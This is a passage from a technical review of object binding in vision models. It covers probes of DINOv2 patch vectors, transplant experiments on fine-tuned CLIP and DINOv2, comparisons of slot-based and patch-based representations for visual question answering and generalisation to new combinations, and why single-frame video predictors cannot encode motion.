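| Half shuffled | 41.03% | 31.39% | 0.6591 |
| All shuffled | 39.20% | 28.19% | 0.6749 |
| Moved halfway to the object's average | 44.91% | 36.37% | Not measured |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.59% | 37.02% | Not measured |

Shuffling the binding vectors lowered the instance segmentation score by almost 7 points, compared with 5 points for semantic segmentation, as one would expect if the vectors help to tell individual objects apart. Replacing the vectors with averages raised the instance segmentation score by about 2 points, as expected, because the averages were computed from the true outlines and so contained information about the correct answer.

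The rise in the crop-matching loss is the best evidence that DINOv2 uses binding information, because DINOv2 was trained on this task. Completely shuffling the binding vectors raised the loss by 9%, so the later layers depend on something in those vectors. It may not be binding, since the same part of the vector could also encode the kind of object, its texture or its position, and moving any of these to the wrong patches would also raise the loss. Li and colleagues report no control that shuffles an equally large part of the vector chosen at random.

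Attention provides weaker evidence. In the middle layers, the weight one patch gave another correlated with the probe's score for the pair, at r = 0.163 and r = 0.201 in the two cases that Li and colleagues show. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in attention, and patches on the same object also tend to be near each other and look alike. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks. DINOv2 uses the part of its representation where the probe finds object information, but it isn't clear that it uses the object information itself, so the experiments fall between the second and fourth grades.

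### How far the signal reaches

A probe that is 90% accurate overall could be much less accurate on hard pairs than on easy ones. The preprint *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) examined how the probe's output changes with the distance between patches. The main experiments used DINOv2-Large and its successor DINOv3-Large on ADE20K, with equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs in training.

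For pairs on the same object, the probability that the probe assigned to "same" fell with distance and then levelled off. Singal fitted the formula

P(same | d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance in patches, λ is the length scale of the decay and c is the floor. On COCO, another collection of photographs with outlined objects, DINOv3's probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 beyond fifteen patches, with λ ≈ 5.5 and c ≈ 0.43. The part that decays therefore drops to 37% of its initial size at 5.5 patches and to 5% at 16.5.

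Accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for those of 64 or more. On the grid that Li and colleagues used, 64 patches cover less than 5% of the photograph, so this group includes many objects of ordinary size. The drop seems to come more from the distance between patches than from the size of the object. For pairs 10 to 15 patches apart, DINOv3's average probability that the patches shared an object was 0.59 on objects of 8 to 16 patches and 0.54 on objects of more than 64.

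Singal accepts that some decay is expected because nearby patches look alike. The probe may add to it. In photographs, nearby patches share an object more often than distant ones, so when the vectors are inconclusive, a probe is most accurate if it predicts "same" for near pairs and "different" for far ones. The size of the decay did depend on the probe. Between near and far pairs, the probability for DINOv3 dropped by 0.19 with a quadratic probe and by 0.44 with a small neural network.

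Singal considers the floor more important and interprets it as a part of the signal that depends on the kind of object rather than its location. The evidence is that probes correctly rejected pairs of patches on two different objects 12 to 13 points less often when the objects were of the same class, such as two chairs. The deficit remained when Singal compared only pairs at similar distances (12.6 points) or objects of similar size (13.1). For a classifier based on the similarity of the two vectors, the deficit was only 4.8 points with DINOv2 and 6.0 with DINOv3. On COCO the deficit was 10.5 points overall, but 27.8 for objects smaller than 24 patches.

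The floor is hard to interpret by itself. A value of 0.43 means that the probe assigns distant patches of one object a slightly higher probability of being on different objects than on the same one. This could still reflect binding only if the value for distant patches on different objects is clearly lower.

The merging of the red cars in DINOv2's late layers may not be typical. Li and colleagues concluded from their test images that the model's last layers group objects by class. But Singal, using a much larger sample of photographs, found that DINOv2's same-class deficit was largest halfway through the network, at 13.5 points, and smallest at the final layer, at 4.0. Singal tested only four layers per model.

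Two further results give more support to the idea that the signal follows objects. A patch on part of an object, such as the handle of a mug, and a patch on the rest of it were as likely to count as one object as two patches within the whole. Partial occlusion made almost no difference once Singal compared objects of similar size.

To compare training objectives, Singal measured how often a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, where chance is 0.5. On COCO, the rate was 0.85 for CLIP and 0.54 for MAE. CLIP's signal decayed with distance, with λ ≈ 7.6 and a floor of about 0.42. The MAE result agrees with Li and colleagues, but Singal tested only one layer and one probe per model. MAE's best layer in the earlier study was close to the input, so a test of a single layer could easily miss it.

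Singal and Li and colleagues use "linear" differently. Singal's linear probe takes a weighted sum of the products xᵢyᵢ, so it is the same as Li and colleagues' diagonal quadratic probe. Its success therefore does not contradict their finding that a truly linear probe does badly. The accuracies are not directly comparable, because Singal balanced the pairs and reports same-object pairs separately.

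Across the photographs, a probe can usually link neighbouring patches of an object, but it is much less reliable at linking the object's far ends or at separating the object from another of the same kind. This performance falls short of the third grade, separation.

### Judging whether two objects are the same

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, tested separation and use more directly, with images generated by a program. They fine-tuned all the weights of pretrained transformers on the task, whereas the models above were frozen. Their results therefore show what the models can learn after pretraining, not what pretraining alone provides.

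Each image contains flat objects on a white background, in any combination of 16 shapes and 16 colours. In the discrimination task, the model decides whether two objects match in both shape and colour. In the relational match-to-sample task, it decides whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is "same" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. Children younger than six struggle with this kind of task.

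The models trained on 6,400 images. Lepori and colleagues varied the pixels within each colour and shifted the objects slightly, so that comparing single pixels would not work. They also built a harder test from scenes rendered in the 3D program Blender, which show pairs of objects on a table with varied backgrounds and camera angles. None of the models trained on the Blender scenes. The results table includes DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, and guessing gives 50% in every column.

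| Pretraining | Images in pretraining | Discrimination | Match-to-sample | Discrimination in Blender scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet labels | 14.2 million | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% |
| DINO | 1.28 million | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% |
| MAE | 1.28 million | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% |
| None | 0 | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

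To find out how the models did this, Lepori and colleagues measured how much of the attention from an object's patches went to patches outside the object. They did this for each of the 12 attention heads in every layer, which compute attention weights in parallel. In CLIP, attention stayed mostly within each object during the first six layers. It then moved to the other object in the pair and, in the match-to-sample task, to the other pair after that. They call the early layers the perceptual stage and the later ones the relational stage.

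DINOv2 had the same two stages, and the ImageNet model had a looser version. MAE and DINO mixed the two kinds of attention throughout but still scored between 87% and 98% on the flat shapes, so a model can solve the tasks without the two stages. Having the two stages also doesn't guarantee a general solution, since DINOv2 showed both on the Blender scenes while doing no better than chance.

### Transplanting a colour or a shape

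Lepori and colleagues then changed the representation of one object while the model was running. Suppose an image contains an orange cross and a brown cross, so the right answer is "different". They ran the model on a second image with a brown object, and replaced the part of the orange cross's representation that encodes colour with the same part of that object's representation. If this part encodes only colour, the model should now answer "same". The right answer for the second image was also "different", so copying the answer from one image to the other could not produce this change.

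Distributed alignment search uses training to find the right part of the patch vectors to replace. It freezes the model and learns how to rotate the vectors and which of the rotated numbers to replace. Other researchers have criticised it as flexible enough to create effects that do not reflect how a model normally works. Lepori and colleagues therefore tested the learned replacement on new images and added a control in which they copied from the wrong object in the second image. The control changed the answers no more often than chance.

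With the right object, the replacements worked in the early layers of CLIP and DINOv2, for both shape and colour. In CLIP, they succeeded no more often than chance from layer 5 onward, presumably because the model had already compared the objects by then. The effect was weaker in the other models.

They also replaced the colours or shapes of both objects with vectors that did not come from any real object. A completely general comparison would treat any two equal vectors as "same". Sums of two real colour vectors worked well and averages fairly well, but random vectors did not work at all. The comparison therefore extends somewhat beyond the colours and shapes in training, but it is not fully abstract.

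In the match-to-sample task, a linear probe could decode from CLIP's middle layers whether a pair of objects matched. In a final intervention at layer 5, adding the probe's direction for "different" to a matching pair made the model treat the pair as different, while adding the direction for "same" to a matching pair had little effect. The intervention also worked in DINOv2, but much less well in DINO, MAE and the ImageNet model.

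These experiments provide evidence of the third and fourth grades for fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2. Changing one object's encoded colour leaves its shape and the other object intact, and the model's answer changes to match the new colour. No experiment on the frozen models has produced evidence this strong.

However, the images make the objects easy to separate. Lepori and colleagues placed each object so that it occupied exactly four patches, or one in models with larger patches, and no patch contained parts of two objects. The patches therefore perform much of the function of slots. When each object occupies one patch, the network does not have to group patches into objects, and an object's colour and shape belong together because they are in the same vector.

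### New combinations and the role of pretraining

Lepori and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with only two colours for each shape, which left 224 of the 256 combinations for testing. In the discrimination task, accuracy on the held-out combinations was 98.5% for CLIP and DINOv2, between 94% and 96% for the other pretrained models, and 76.0% for the model without pretraining. In the match-to-sample task, accuracy was 98.3% for CLIP, 94.7% for DINOv2, and 84% to 85% for the other three.

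This contrasts sharply with CLIP's whole-image vector, which Uselis and colleagues could not predict for held-out combinations. Comparing two objects is easier than naming them because the model only has to detect a mismatch. Fine-tuning could also adapt the features to these shapes.

Models in which the transplants of colour and shape worked better also did better on held-out combinations and on entirely new shapes and colours. This correlation is based on at most six models. As Lepori and colleagues note, some of the images used to train the transplants also contained held-out combinations, so a link with performance on those combinations is not very surprising.

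Adding the missing structure to transformers without pretraining gave more direct evidence. One extra loss made the network store shape and colour in separate halves of each patch vector. Another steered attention first within objects and then between them. In the discrimination task, either loss alone raised accuracy on held-out combinations from 76.0%, one to 86.1% and the other to 92.3%. The match-to-sample task required both losses, which together raised accuracy from 50.0% to 77.4%. Separate encodings of shape and colour therefore help a network learn these tasks, although here the designers imposed them through a loss.

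Lepori and colleagues suggest that the amount of pretraining data, more than the objective, explains why CLIP and DINOv2 develop the two stages so clearly. Their results for DINO and MAE, which were both pretrained on 1.28 million images but with very different objectives, fit this suggestion. Neither model had the two stages, and MAE was slightly more accurate than DINO on the flat shapes. Li and colleagues attribute MAE's weakness to its objective, but they compared it with DINOv2 and CLIP, which were trained on more than a hundred times as many images. They did not test the original DINO, which would have been a closer match.

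### Photographs centred on objects

Even if DINOv2 represents objects, it may do so only because of how its training photographs were composed. Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020) raised this objection to earlier models that learned by matching crops, in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*. An ImageNet photograph usually has one object in the middle, so matching two crops of it teaches the network that the object's parts belong together, whereas two crops of a living room might show a sofa and a refrigerator, and a network that gives them similar vectors is learning to ignore the difference.

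They tested this with MoCo v2, a convolutional network. One copy trained on 118,000 COCO photographs, which often show several objects. Another trained on the same number of single objects, cut out of COCO using hand-drawn boxes, and a third trained on a random tenth of ImageNet. Each copy was then tested on classifying objects in photographs from Pascal, a standard collection, either in the full picture or cut out individually. The scores are mean average precision, which is 100 for a perfect classifier.

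| Training images | Full photographs | Single objects |
|---|---|---|
| COCO scenes | 64.39 | 71.94 |
| Objects cut out of COCO | 59.6 | 75.29 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 62.32 | 73.85 |

Training on single objects rather than whole scenes improved the network's recognition of single objects by 3.35 points. Training on scenes worked better for full photographs, perhaps because a sofa is a good clue that a television is nearby. Centring had a real but modest effect. Training on all of ImageNet instead of a tenth of it raised the single-object score by more than 16 points, to 90.03.

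Purushwalkam and Gupta also found that motion in video can partly substitute for centred photographs, although their videos came from a collection made for object tracking. They used an automatic method to propose regions in video frames, followed each region through time and trained MoCo v2 to match its earlier and later views. This model scored 75.86 on single objects, compared with 70.91 for ordinary training on frames from the same videos. Using tracks marked by people gave almost the same score, 76.16.

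The objection also applies to DINOv2. From 1.2 billion web images, Oquab and colleagues selected those that most resembled images in chosen collections, including ImageNet. DINOv2 then learned to match crops of images from the resulting set of 142 million. CLIP and the supervised model do not depend on matching crops, but the captions and labels they learn from often name objects.

MAE is the only one of the four without such a source. It trains on ImageNet, so its photographs are just as centred, but its objective never requires two views of an object to have similar vectors. It also needs little cropping. When He and colleagues used no crops or other alterations, its accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning fell only from 84.9% to 84.0%. MAE's poor result on the same-object probe shows that centred photographs alone are not enough. It is also what one would expect if the crops, captions and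 labels taught the other models about objects, though the difference in the amount of data could explain it too.

This counts against the strongest form of convergence, in which any capable learner ends up with an accessible representation of objects, but it does not show that MAE discards object information. MAE's features are generally hard to use with simple probes. A linear classifier on the frozen network reached 73.5% on ImageNet, 11.4 points less than fine-tuning. He and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the encoder's last layers, which specialise in reconstruction. That cannot fully explain the result of the same-object probe, because Li and colleagues tested the earlier layers too. But the fine-tuned MAE compared shapes and colours about as well as models trained on labels, and far better than a network without pretraining, so its pretraining had left it with features useful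 for comparing objects.

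## The same vision encoder with and without slots

DINOv2 turns a 224 × 224 image into 256 patch vectors, and a single object can cover dozens of them. A researcher can freeze DINOv2, train a small module to condense the patch vectors into seven slots, and compare the patch vectors and the slots on the same task. This isolates the effect of slots better than comparing a plain VAE with a slot model, because the patch vectors and the slots come from the same encoder.

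### Training slots on a frozen encoder

*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (Seitzer, Horn and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual method, DINOSAUR, to make Slot Attention work on photographs. A frozen vision transformer computes the patch vectors. Slot Attention then starts with random vectors as slots and compares each slot with every patch. A softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1 across the slots for each patch, so the slots compete for patches. A small network updates each slot using the weighted average of the patch vectors. Slot Attention repeats the comparison and update, typically three times.

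To train the slots, a decoder tries to rebuild the patch vectors from them. In the simpler of two designs, it processes each slot k separately, and for every position in the image it outputs a predicted patch vector ŷₖ and a weight mₖ. The weights at each position again add up to 1 across the slots. The reconstruction is

y = Σₖ mₖŷₖ

and training reduces the squared error ‖y − h‖², where h contains the encoder's patch vectors. The method needs no labels.

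Rebuilding patch vectors works much better on photographs than rebuilding pixels. When Seitzer and colleagues used pixels as the target, the slots divided photographs into stripes, even with a pretrained DINO encoder. They argue that the pixel loss rewards matching low-level features such as colour, whereas DINO's features are fairly uniform within an object.

Features from other transformers also worked as targets, including MAE's, which had done badly on the same-object probe. In this experiment, Seitzer and colleagues trained a new convolutional encoder together with the slots. On COCO photographs, the slots' agreement with the true object outlines was 40.9 with DINO's features as the target and 37.7 with MAE's, on a scale where 100 is perfect. On a second, overlap-based measure, MAE's features did as well as DINO's. MAE's features are therefore organised by object to some extent, though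 the new encoder and the slots also contribute to the grouping.

Slots computed from frozen patch vectors cannot contain any information about the image that the patch vectors lack, and they may lose some. What the slot module learned in training can help it interpret the patch vectors, but adds no facts about a new image. If slots do better on a task, they must make the information easier to use or leave out details that interfere with the task.

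### Answering questions from patches or slots

*Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering* (Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 types of representation by training a second network to answer questions from each. A typical question asks for the shape of the object to the right of the green cube, so answering well requires some binding.

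A frozen language model encodes the question. The downstream model, a transformer with 2, 5 or 15 layers, receives the encoded question and either the patch vectors or the slots, and chooses an answer from a fixed list. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained 684 downstream models on three sets of rendered scenes and on GQA and VQA-v2, two sets of questions about photographs. They kept only the VQA-v2 questions whose answer was yes, no or a number.

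The table shows accuracy with 15-layer downstream models, except on VQA-v2, where it shows accuracy with two-layer models because larger ones overfitted. DINOSAURv2 is DINOSAUR with DINOv2 as the encoder. STEVE is a slot model trained on each dataset's images, without a pretrained encoder.

| Representation | CLEVR | CLEVRTex | Multi-dSprites | GQA | VQA-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patches | 98.9% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 51.3% | 58.4% |
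| DINOSAURv2 slots | 94.3% | 93.9% | 94.4% | 51.1% | 61.3% |
| MAE patches | 99.0% | 91.1% | 97.1% | 47.1% | 56.5% |
| CLIP patches | 96.5% | 75.1% | 94.1% | 47.3% | 57.2% |
| STEVE slots | 96.5% | 86.8% | 97.9% | 41.6% | 53.8% |
| Slot Attention | 92.5% | 55.3% | 95.4% | Not reported | Not reported |
| VAE | 54.5% | 51.9% | 76.8% | Not reported | Not reported |

With a 15-layer downstream model, DINOv2's patches and slots scored within 0.2 points of each other on CLEVRTex, Multi-dSprites and GQA. With two layers, the slots did better on all three datasets, and with five, the patches did almost as well as the slots. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues conclude that the patch vectors contain the necessary information, but less explicitly. On rendered scenes, DINOv2's patches therefore reach the first grade for bound attributes, and slots bring the same information closer to the second.

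Training the downstream model also takes more compute with patches, because the model has to process 256 image vectors instead of 6 to 11. With DINOv2 or MAE patches, a batch of 128 questions did not fit on one GPU, so Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues had to process it in four parts.

MAE's patches did about as well as DINOv2's on rendered scenes, so its weak result on the same-object probe doesn't mean that it discards objects' attributes. However, its patches may need a larger downstream model, and they scored 4.2 points lower than DINOv2's on GQA.

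On CLEVR, DINOSAURv2's slots lost colour information that the patches had kept. The downstream model answered 99.7% of questions about an object's colour correctly with patches and 63.0% with slots. For shape, material and size, the slots were within three points of the patches. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues attribute the poor result on CLEVR to DINOSAURv2's sensitivity to its training settings. The slot format itself is not at fault, since ordinary Slot Attention, which reconstructs pixels, scored 93.5% on the same colour questions. Perhaps colour accounts for so little of DINOv2's features that a slot can omit it without increasing the training loss much. The CLEVRTex questions do not ask about colour or material, so they do not test whether slots lose that information there too.

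On Multi-dSprites, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues gave the VAE a 20-layer downstream model, eight times as many training images and five times as many training steps. The VAE still did worse than DINOv2's patches or the slots from Slot Attention did with a two-layer downstream model.

### Combinations kept out of training

These tests did not deliberately hold out any combinations of attributes, but Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues did in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, using new scenes in the style of CLEVRTex, Super-CLEVR and MOVi-C. They compared the patch features of DINOv2 and SigLIP2, an encoder trained on images and text, with slots computed from those features.

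The CLEVRTex scenes use eight shapes, three sizes and eight materials, which give 192 possible objects. Each scene contains three to six objects. The test scenes contain only objects from a reserved fifth of the 192, about 38. The easy training set uses the other 154 or so, the medium set about 77 of those and the hard set about 38 of those.

Suppose one of the reserved objects is a large teapot covered in blue denim. The training scenes can still contain large objects, other teapots and other denim objects. If the split is random, the easy set has about a 4% chance of containing neither a small nor a medium denim teapot, so the test object usually differs from a training object only in size. In the hard set, the chance is about 64%, so the test object usually combines a shape and material that never appear together in training.

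Super-CLEVR has 2,688 possible objects. Models generalised so well with these proportions that Kapl and colleagues cut its training sets to 10%, 5% and 1% of the objects. MOVi-C has 36 kinds of object in three sizes, or 108 combinations. Its hard training set has about 22 of these combinations, so at least 14 kinds of object never appear in it. Kapl and colleagues state that every property of the test objects occurs in training, which can be true for this split only if no test object belongs to a missing kind.

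The easy, medium and hard training sets each contain 40,000 images, so they differ in diversity but not in size. To study the effect of size separately, Kapl and colleagues also trained on subsets of 1,024 to 32,768 images. They used two downstream models, one with two layers and one with five, and compared accuracy at equal downstream computation.

The small version of DINOv2 used here outputs 256 patches of 384 numbers each, or 98,304 numbers, 55 times as many as seven slots of 256 numbers. To control for this difference in size, Kapl and colleagues added a cross-attention layer, trained together with the downstream model, that either condensed the patches into seven vectors or expanded the slots to 256 vectors. They also tried grouping the patches with k-means, a standard clustering method that needs no training, and replacing them with the average of each cluster.

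### Results on new combinations

The table shows accuracy on the reserved objects for DINOv2. The last column is for an oracle, a five-layer downstream model that received the true properties of every visible object instead of an image. A five-layer model that received only the question scored between 41% and 49%.

| Training set | Patches, 2 layers | Slots, 2 layers | Patches, 5 layers | Slots, 5 layers | Oracle |
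|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex easy | 69.5% | 76.5% | 85.4% | 82.5% | 99.2% |
| CLEVRTex medium | 58.8% | 71.2% | 70.3% | 73.3% | 97.5% |
| CLEVRTex hard | 50.0% | 55.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% | 76.2% |
| Super-CLEVR easy | 60.9% | 60.6% | 68.1% | 64.6% | 93.3% |
| Super-CLEVR medium | 57.0% | 58.6% | 63.0% | 60.8% | 91.6% |
| Super-CLEVR hard | 49.7% | 50.9% | 51.7% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| MOVi-C easy | 57.5% | 58.5% | 60.0% | 59.2% | 96.3% |
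| MOVi-C medium | 53.6% | 54.7% | 56.0% | 55.6% | 84.2% |
| MOVi-C hard | 51.4% | 53.0% | 54.0% | 54.0% | 78.8% |

With two layers, slots did better than patches on every training set except Super-CLEVR easy. With five layers, patches did better on all three easy sets and two of the three medium ones.

Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots are superior for harder generalisation, but with a five-layer downstream model the slots' lead on the hard sets was at most 0.4 points. Changing the downstream model's depth or width had a larger effect. On CLEVRTex hard, scores across these changes ranged from 52.2% to 56.2% for patches and from 53.5% to 55.5% for slots. With the widest model, patches were ahead by 1.7 points.

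Results with SigLIP2 were similar. With two layers, its slots scored higher than its patches on all nine training sets, by 1.5 to 9.7 points. With five layers, slots scored slightly higher on CLEVRTex hard and MOVi-C hard, but patches scored higher on Super-CLEVR hard, 54.3% to 53.5%.

Seven slots may also be too few, even though the scenes have at most six objects and a background. With 11 slots and a five-layer downstream model, DINOSAURv2 scored 85.7%, 74.3% and 56.8% on the three CLEVRTex sets, higher than the patches on all three. Kapl and colleagues tested this only on CLEVRTex, so extra slots might not help as much elsewhere.

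Slots have a clearer advantage in computation. Each training step of the downstream model took roughly four times as much computation with DINOv2's patches as with slots. On Super-CLEVR easy, the patches needed 1.5 times the computation to match the slots' best accuracy, and finished 3.5 points ahead after three times as much. On the hard set, they did not overtake the slots even with three times the computation. These totals exclude the 300,000 steps used to train the slot module, though that training matters less if many downstream models use the same slots.

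Slots also needed fewer training images. On MOVi-C easy with two layers, slots outperformed patches at every training size. With five layers, patches matched or slightly outperformed slots only with the full 40,000 images.

### Easier access or something else

Much of the slots' advantage comes from making information easier to access. On CLEVRTex medium, their lead over DINOv2's patches fell from more than 12 points to 3 when the model using these representations had five layers instead of two. On CLEVRTex easy, the same change turned a 7-point lead into a 2.9-point deficit. The patches must already have contained the relevant information, since the larger model could extract it.

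With a five-layer downstream model, patches scored 92.9% on familiar combinations in CLEVRTex hard and slots scored 90.2%, but the two were equal on new combinations. One possible reason is that patches contain more details specific to the training objects, which a large downstream model can memorise. Slots may help by discarding some of these details.

Having fewer numbers to memorise is not enough by itself to match slots. Patches condensed into seven vectors by cross-attention did worse than slots on all nine training sets with two layers, and on seven of the nine with five layers. Seven k-means clusters did much worse still, scoring 52.7% on CLEVRTex easy compared with 82.5% for slots.

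But the cross-attention layer learned only from the questions and answers, whereas the slot module first learned to rebuild patch vectors on the rendered images. The slot module's advantage could come from this extra training rather than from Slot Attention. Kapl and colleagues also tried a cross-attention module in place of Slot Attention for the extra training. It did worse, but they suggest it may have needed more tuning, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of the slot format from that of the extra training.

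On MOVi-C easy, patches and slots scored less than a point apart, and both were more than 36 points below the oracle, which had a perfect list of the objects. Much of the shortfall must therefore come from the images or the encoder rather than the format. On the hard sets, even the oracle scored only 67% to 79%, so dividing a scene correctly into objects doesn't ensure that a downstream model can handle new combinations of their attributes.

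Larger downstream models did not help on the hard CLEVRTex set. With patches as input, accuracy was 55.2% at ten layers and 53.7% at 15, no better than at five. More images of the same objects had limited value, and at low diversity accuracy sometimes levelled off or fell as images were added. More varied objects helped more. With 16,384 images from an easy set, nearly all models matched or beat their accuracy with 40,000 images from the corresponding medium set, whose objects are less varied.

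Slots also inherit any weakness in how the encoder represents new objects. Uselis and colleagues found that DINOv2's whole-image vectors for new combinations of colour and shape were hard to predict from its vectors for familiar combinations. If its patch vectors have the same problem, a slot can collect the features of a denim teapot in one place, but this won't make them more like the features of other teapots and other denim objects.

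### Slots as input to a language model

In *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) connected slots or patches to two language models, with about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, which are much larger downstream models than a five-layer transformer. They first trained a small network to convert the image vectors into inputs for the language model, then trained the network and the language model on questions and instructions about images. They tested the models on photographs without further training.

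The table compares DINOv2's 196 patch vectors with DINOSAURv2's seven slots, using the larger language model. In the last column, random noise replaces the image vectors.

| Test | Patches | Slots | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 61.8% | 56.3% | 40.3% |
| VQA-v2 | 74.9% | 66.2% | 45.8% |
| POPE, whether an object is present | 83.3% | 82.5% | 65.1% |
| OOD-CV, unusual textures and backgrounds | 58.4% | 56.7% | 51.0% |
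| SugarCrepe, choosing between similar captions | 88.1% | 78.2% | 53.3% |
| NaturalBench, questions whose answers depend closely on the image | 9.9% | 6.2% | 0.5% |

Patches did better than slots on all six tests. The largest gap was on SugarCrepe, where slots might have been expected to help because the wrong captions add or replace objects or swap their attributes. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the patches' lead was larger than with the smaller model on GQA, VQA-v2 and SugarCrepe, but narrower on OOD-CV and NaturalBench.

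These results fit the idea that slots make information easier to use but lose some of it. With a two-layer downstream model, slots scored 2.9 points higher than patches on Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues' reduced version of VQA-v2. A language model can make better use of the patches, so the information missing from the slots matters more. However, Singh and colleagues did not test patches condensed into seven vectors, so the loss could come from having so few vectors rather than from organising information by object. Photographs often contain more than seven things that a question might ask about.

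Slots that matched objects' outlines more accurately were not always more useful. FT-DINOSAUR, a version that also fine-tunes the encoder, matched the true outlines on COCO better than DINOSAURv2 did (34.5% average overlap compared with 27.3%), but with the smaller language model it scored lower on VQA-v2 (61.0% compared with 63.8%). Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues likewise found that STEVE separated objects poorly on CLEVRTex but answered questions about them well. By contrast, Papa and colleagues had found that better separation went with better probe scores in textured scenes, but they compared only two kinds of slot model and used much simpler tasks.

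Singh and colleagues also checked whether correct answers depended on the slots for the relevant objects. For each answer, they found the slots to which the language model's output was most sensitive and measured how well the outlines of those slots overlapped with those objects, counting wrong answers as zero. With the larger language model, DINOSAURv2 scored 12.4% on this measure and 33.2% on a version that ignored which slots had affected the answer. The model often answered correctly while relying heavily on slots that covered other parts of the picture.

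## Video predictors and the motion of visible objects

A photograph can show where a ball is but rarely which way it is rolling. Video shows both, and motion could also help a network find objects, because the parts of a ball move together while the table behind it stays still. Most large video models have no slots. They differ mainly in what they learn to predict:

- V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 predict masked features. One network encodes the visible part of a video, and another predicts the vectors that an encoder would give the hidden part.
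- VideoMAE and VideoMAE V2 predict masked pixels, much as MAE does for still images.
- Frame predictors use past frames to predict the next one, as pixels, as tokens from a learned vocabulary or as a vector.
- Video diffusion models, such as LTX-Video, learn to remove noise from videos. To generate a video, they start with pure noise and remove it over many steps.

Robots can use these predictions to plan actions. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that a version of the model trained further on 62 hours of robot video could plan how to grasp and move objects in new places. The model plans in the encoder's representation, so its plans depend on what information about the objects that representation contains.

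### Predicting contact in Physion

In *Physion*, Bear, Wang and colleagues (2021) made an early comparison of predictors with and without object structure. They simulated and rendered eight kinds of event, including falling dominoes, unstable stacks and cloth draping over objects. Each test video contained a red object and a yellow one, and the task was to predict from the first 1.5 seconds whether the two would touch. Bear and colleagues froze each model and trained a logistic regression on its features, using 1,000 labelled videos for each kind of event. The regression received features of the whole scene, so it did not need a separate description of the red or yellow object.

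People were right 71% of the time. SVG, a convolutional frame predictor without slots, did little better than guessing. OP3 and CSWM also learned only from the rendered videos, but they represent objects separately. OP3, which has slots, was slightly better than SVG, and CSWM was clearly better. A later review, *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023), puts the models with object-centric representations at about 55% to 65% and the others at about 45% to 55%.

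However, the best vision models in Physion had no slots. Their encoders had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and the most accurate was a vision transformer called DeiT. Bear and colleagues conclude that object-centric learning helps, but they count classification as training that encourages a model to learn about objects. If only models with slots count as object-centric, the evidence is mixed. The ImageNet encoders had also seen far more varied images than the models trained only on 16,000 rendered videos.

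None of the vision models seemed to benefit from predicting the future, since adding their predicted features to those of the opening frames did not improve accuracy. Adding features from the complete video, where any contact was visible, did improve it, so the models were better at detecting contact than predicting it. Models that received the true positions of the objects' particles came close to human accuracy, which suggests that the hard part was extracting the objects' state from the images.

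### What a single frame leaves out

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, argue that some frame predictors cannot encode motion because of their training target. Their main example, LeWM, learns to predict a vector for the next frame, and its encoder computes each frame's vector from that frame alone.

Suppose a ball is in the middle of the picture, moving left in one video and right in another. Without motion blur, the picture depends only on the ball's position q, not on its velocity. If g is the rendering program and E is the encoder, the frame's vector is

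z = E(g(q))

The two videos have the same frame at that moment, so they have the same z. No probe can recover the direction of motion from z, even with a larger encoder. The only exception is a world where position determines velocity, such as one where every ball in the middle moves right.

A predictor that sees only this frame also has a problem. Suppose that z is simply the ball's position, with 0 in the middle, and that the ball is equally likely to move one unit left or right. If the model predicts position c, its average squared error is

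½(c − 1)² + ½(c + 1)² = c² + 1

This is smallest when c = 0, so the best prediction is that the ball stays where it is.

Several input frames let a predictor account for velocity, even though each target vector still contains none. Zhang and colleagues tested this on small models they trained. They simulated pairs of videos that began with the same picture but opposite velocities. Predictors with one input frame gave identical predictions for both videos. With three frames, the two predictions differed by 89% of the true difference for a freely moving ball and 112% for a pendulum, but only 21% for a pole on a moving cart.

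They also tested LeWM's released models on four simulated environments. The probes mostly read the state of one body, such as a block or the joints of a robot arm. Linear probes recovered position from a single frame's vector with an R² of 0.94 to 0.98, so position reaches the second grade of evidence. The linear probes recovered velocity no better than chance.

Probes that received the vectors of three consecutive frames also failed to recover velocity. The argument does not predict this, because a probe could subtract one position from the next. The positions may not have been precise enough. If positions have a standard deviation of 1, an R² of 0.95 leaves a typical error of about 0.22 in each. The difference between two positions then has a typical error of about 0.32, assuming the errors are independent. If the object usually moves only 0.05 between frames, the R² for velocity would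 be about 0.02. Three frames were enough in some of Zhang and colleagues' models, where linear probes reached correlations of 0.83 to 0.96 with the true velocity.

Another of their tests is weaker evidence against LeWM. The released model for PushT, in which an agent pushes a block, hardly distinguished between opposite velocities. But PushT normally damps motion as strongly as the simulator allows, and Zhang and colleagues switched the damping off for the test. A model that had learned the original physics correctly would predict that the objects stop.

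Their solution is to give the model a separate motion code, computed from the differences between consecutive frames' vectors. In a planning task that required a pendulum to stop at a target, the model with this code brought the pendulum 55% closer to the target than a predictor with one input frame did. However, a recurrent predictor, which carries information from frame to frame, did about as well as the model with the separate code in two of three environments. A model can therefore use motion without a separate code for it.

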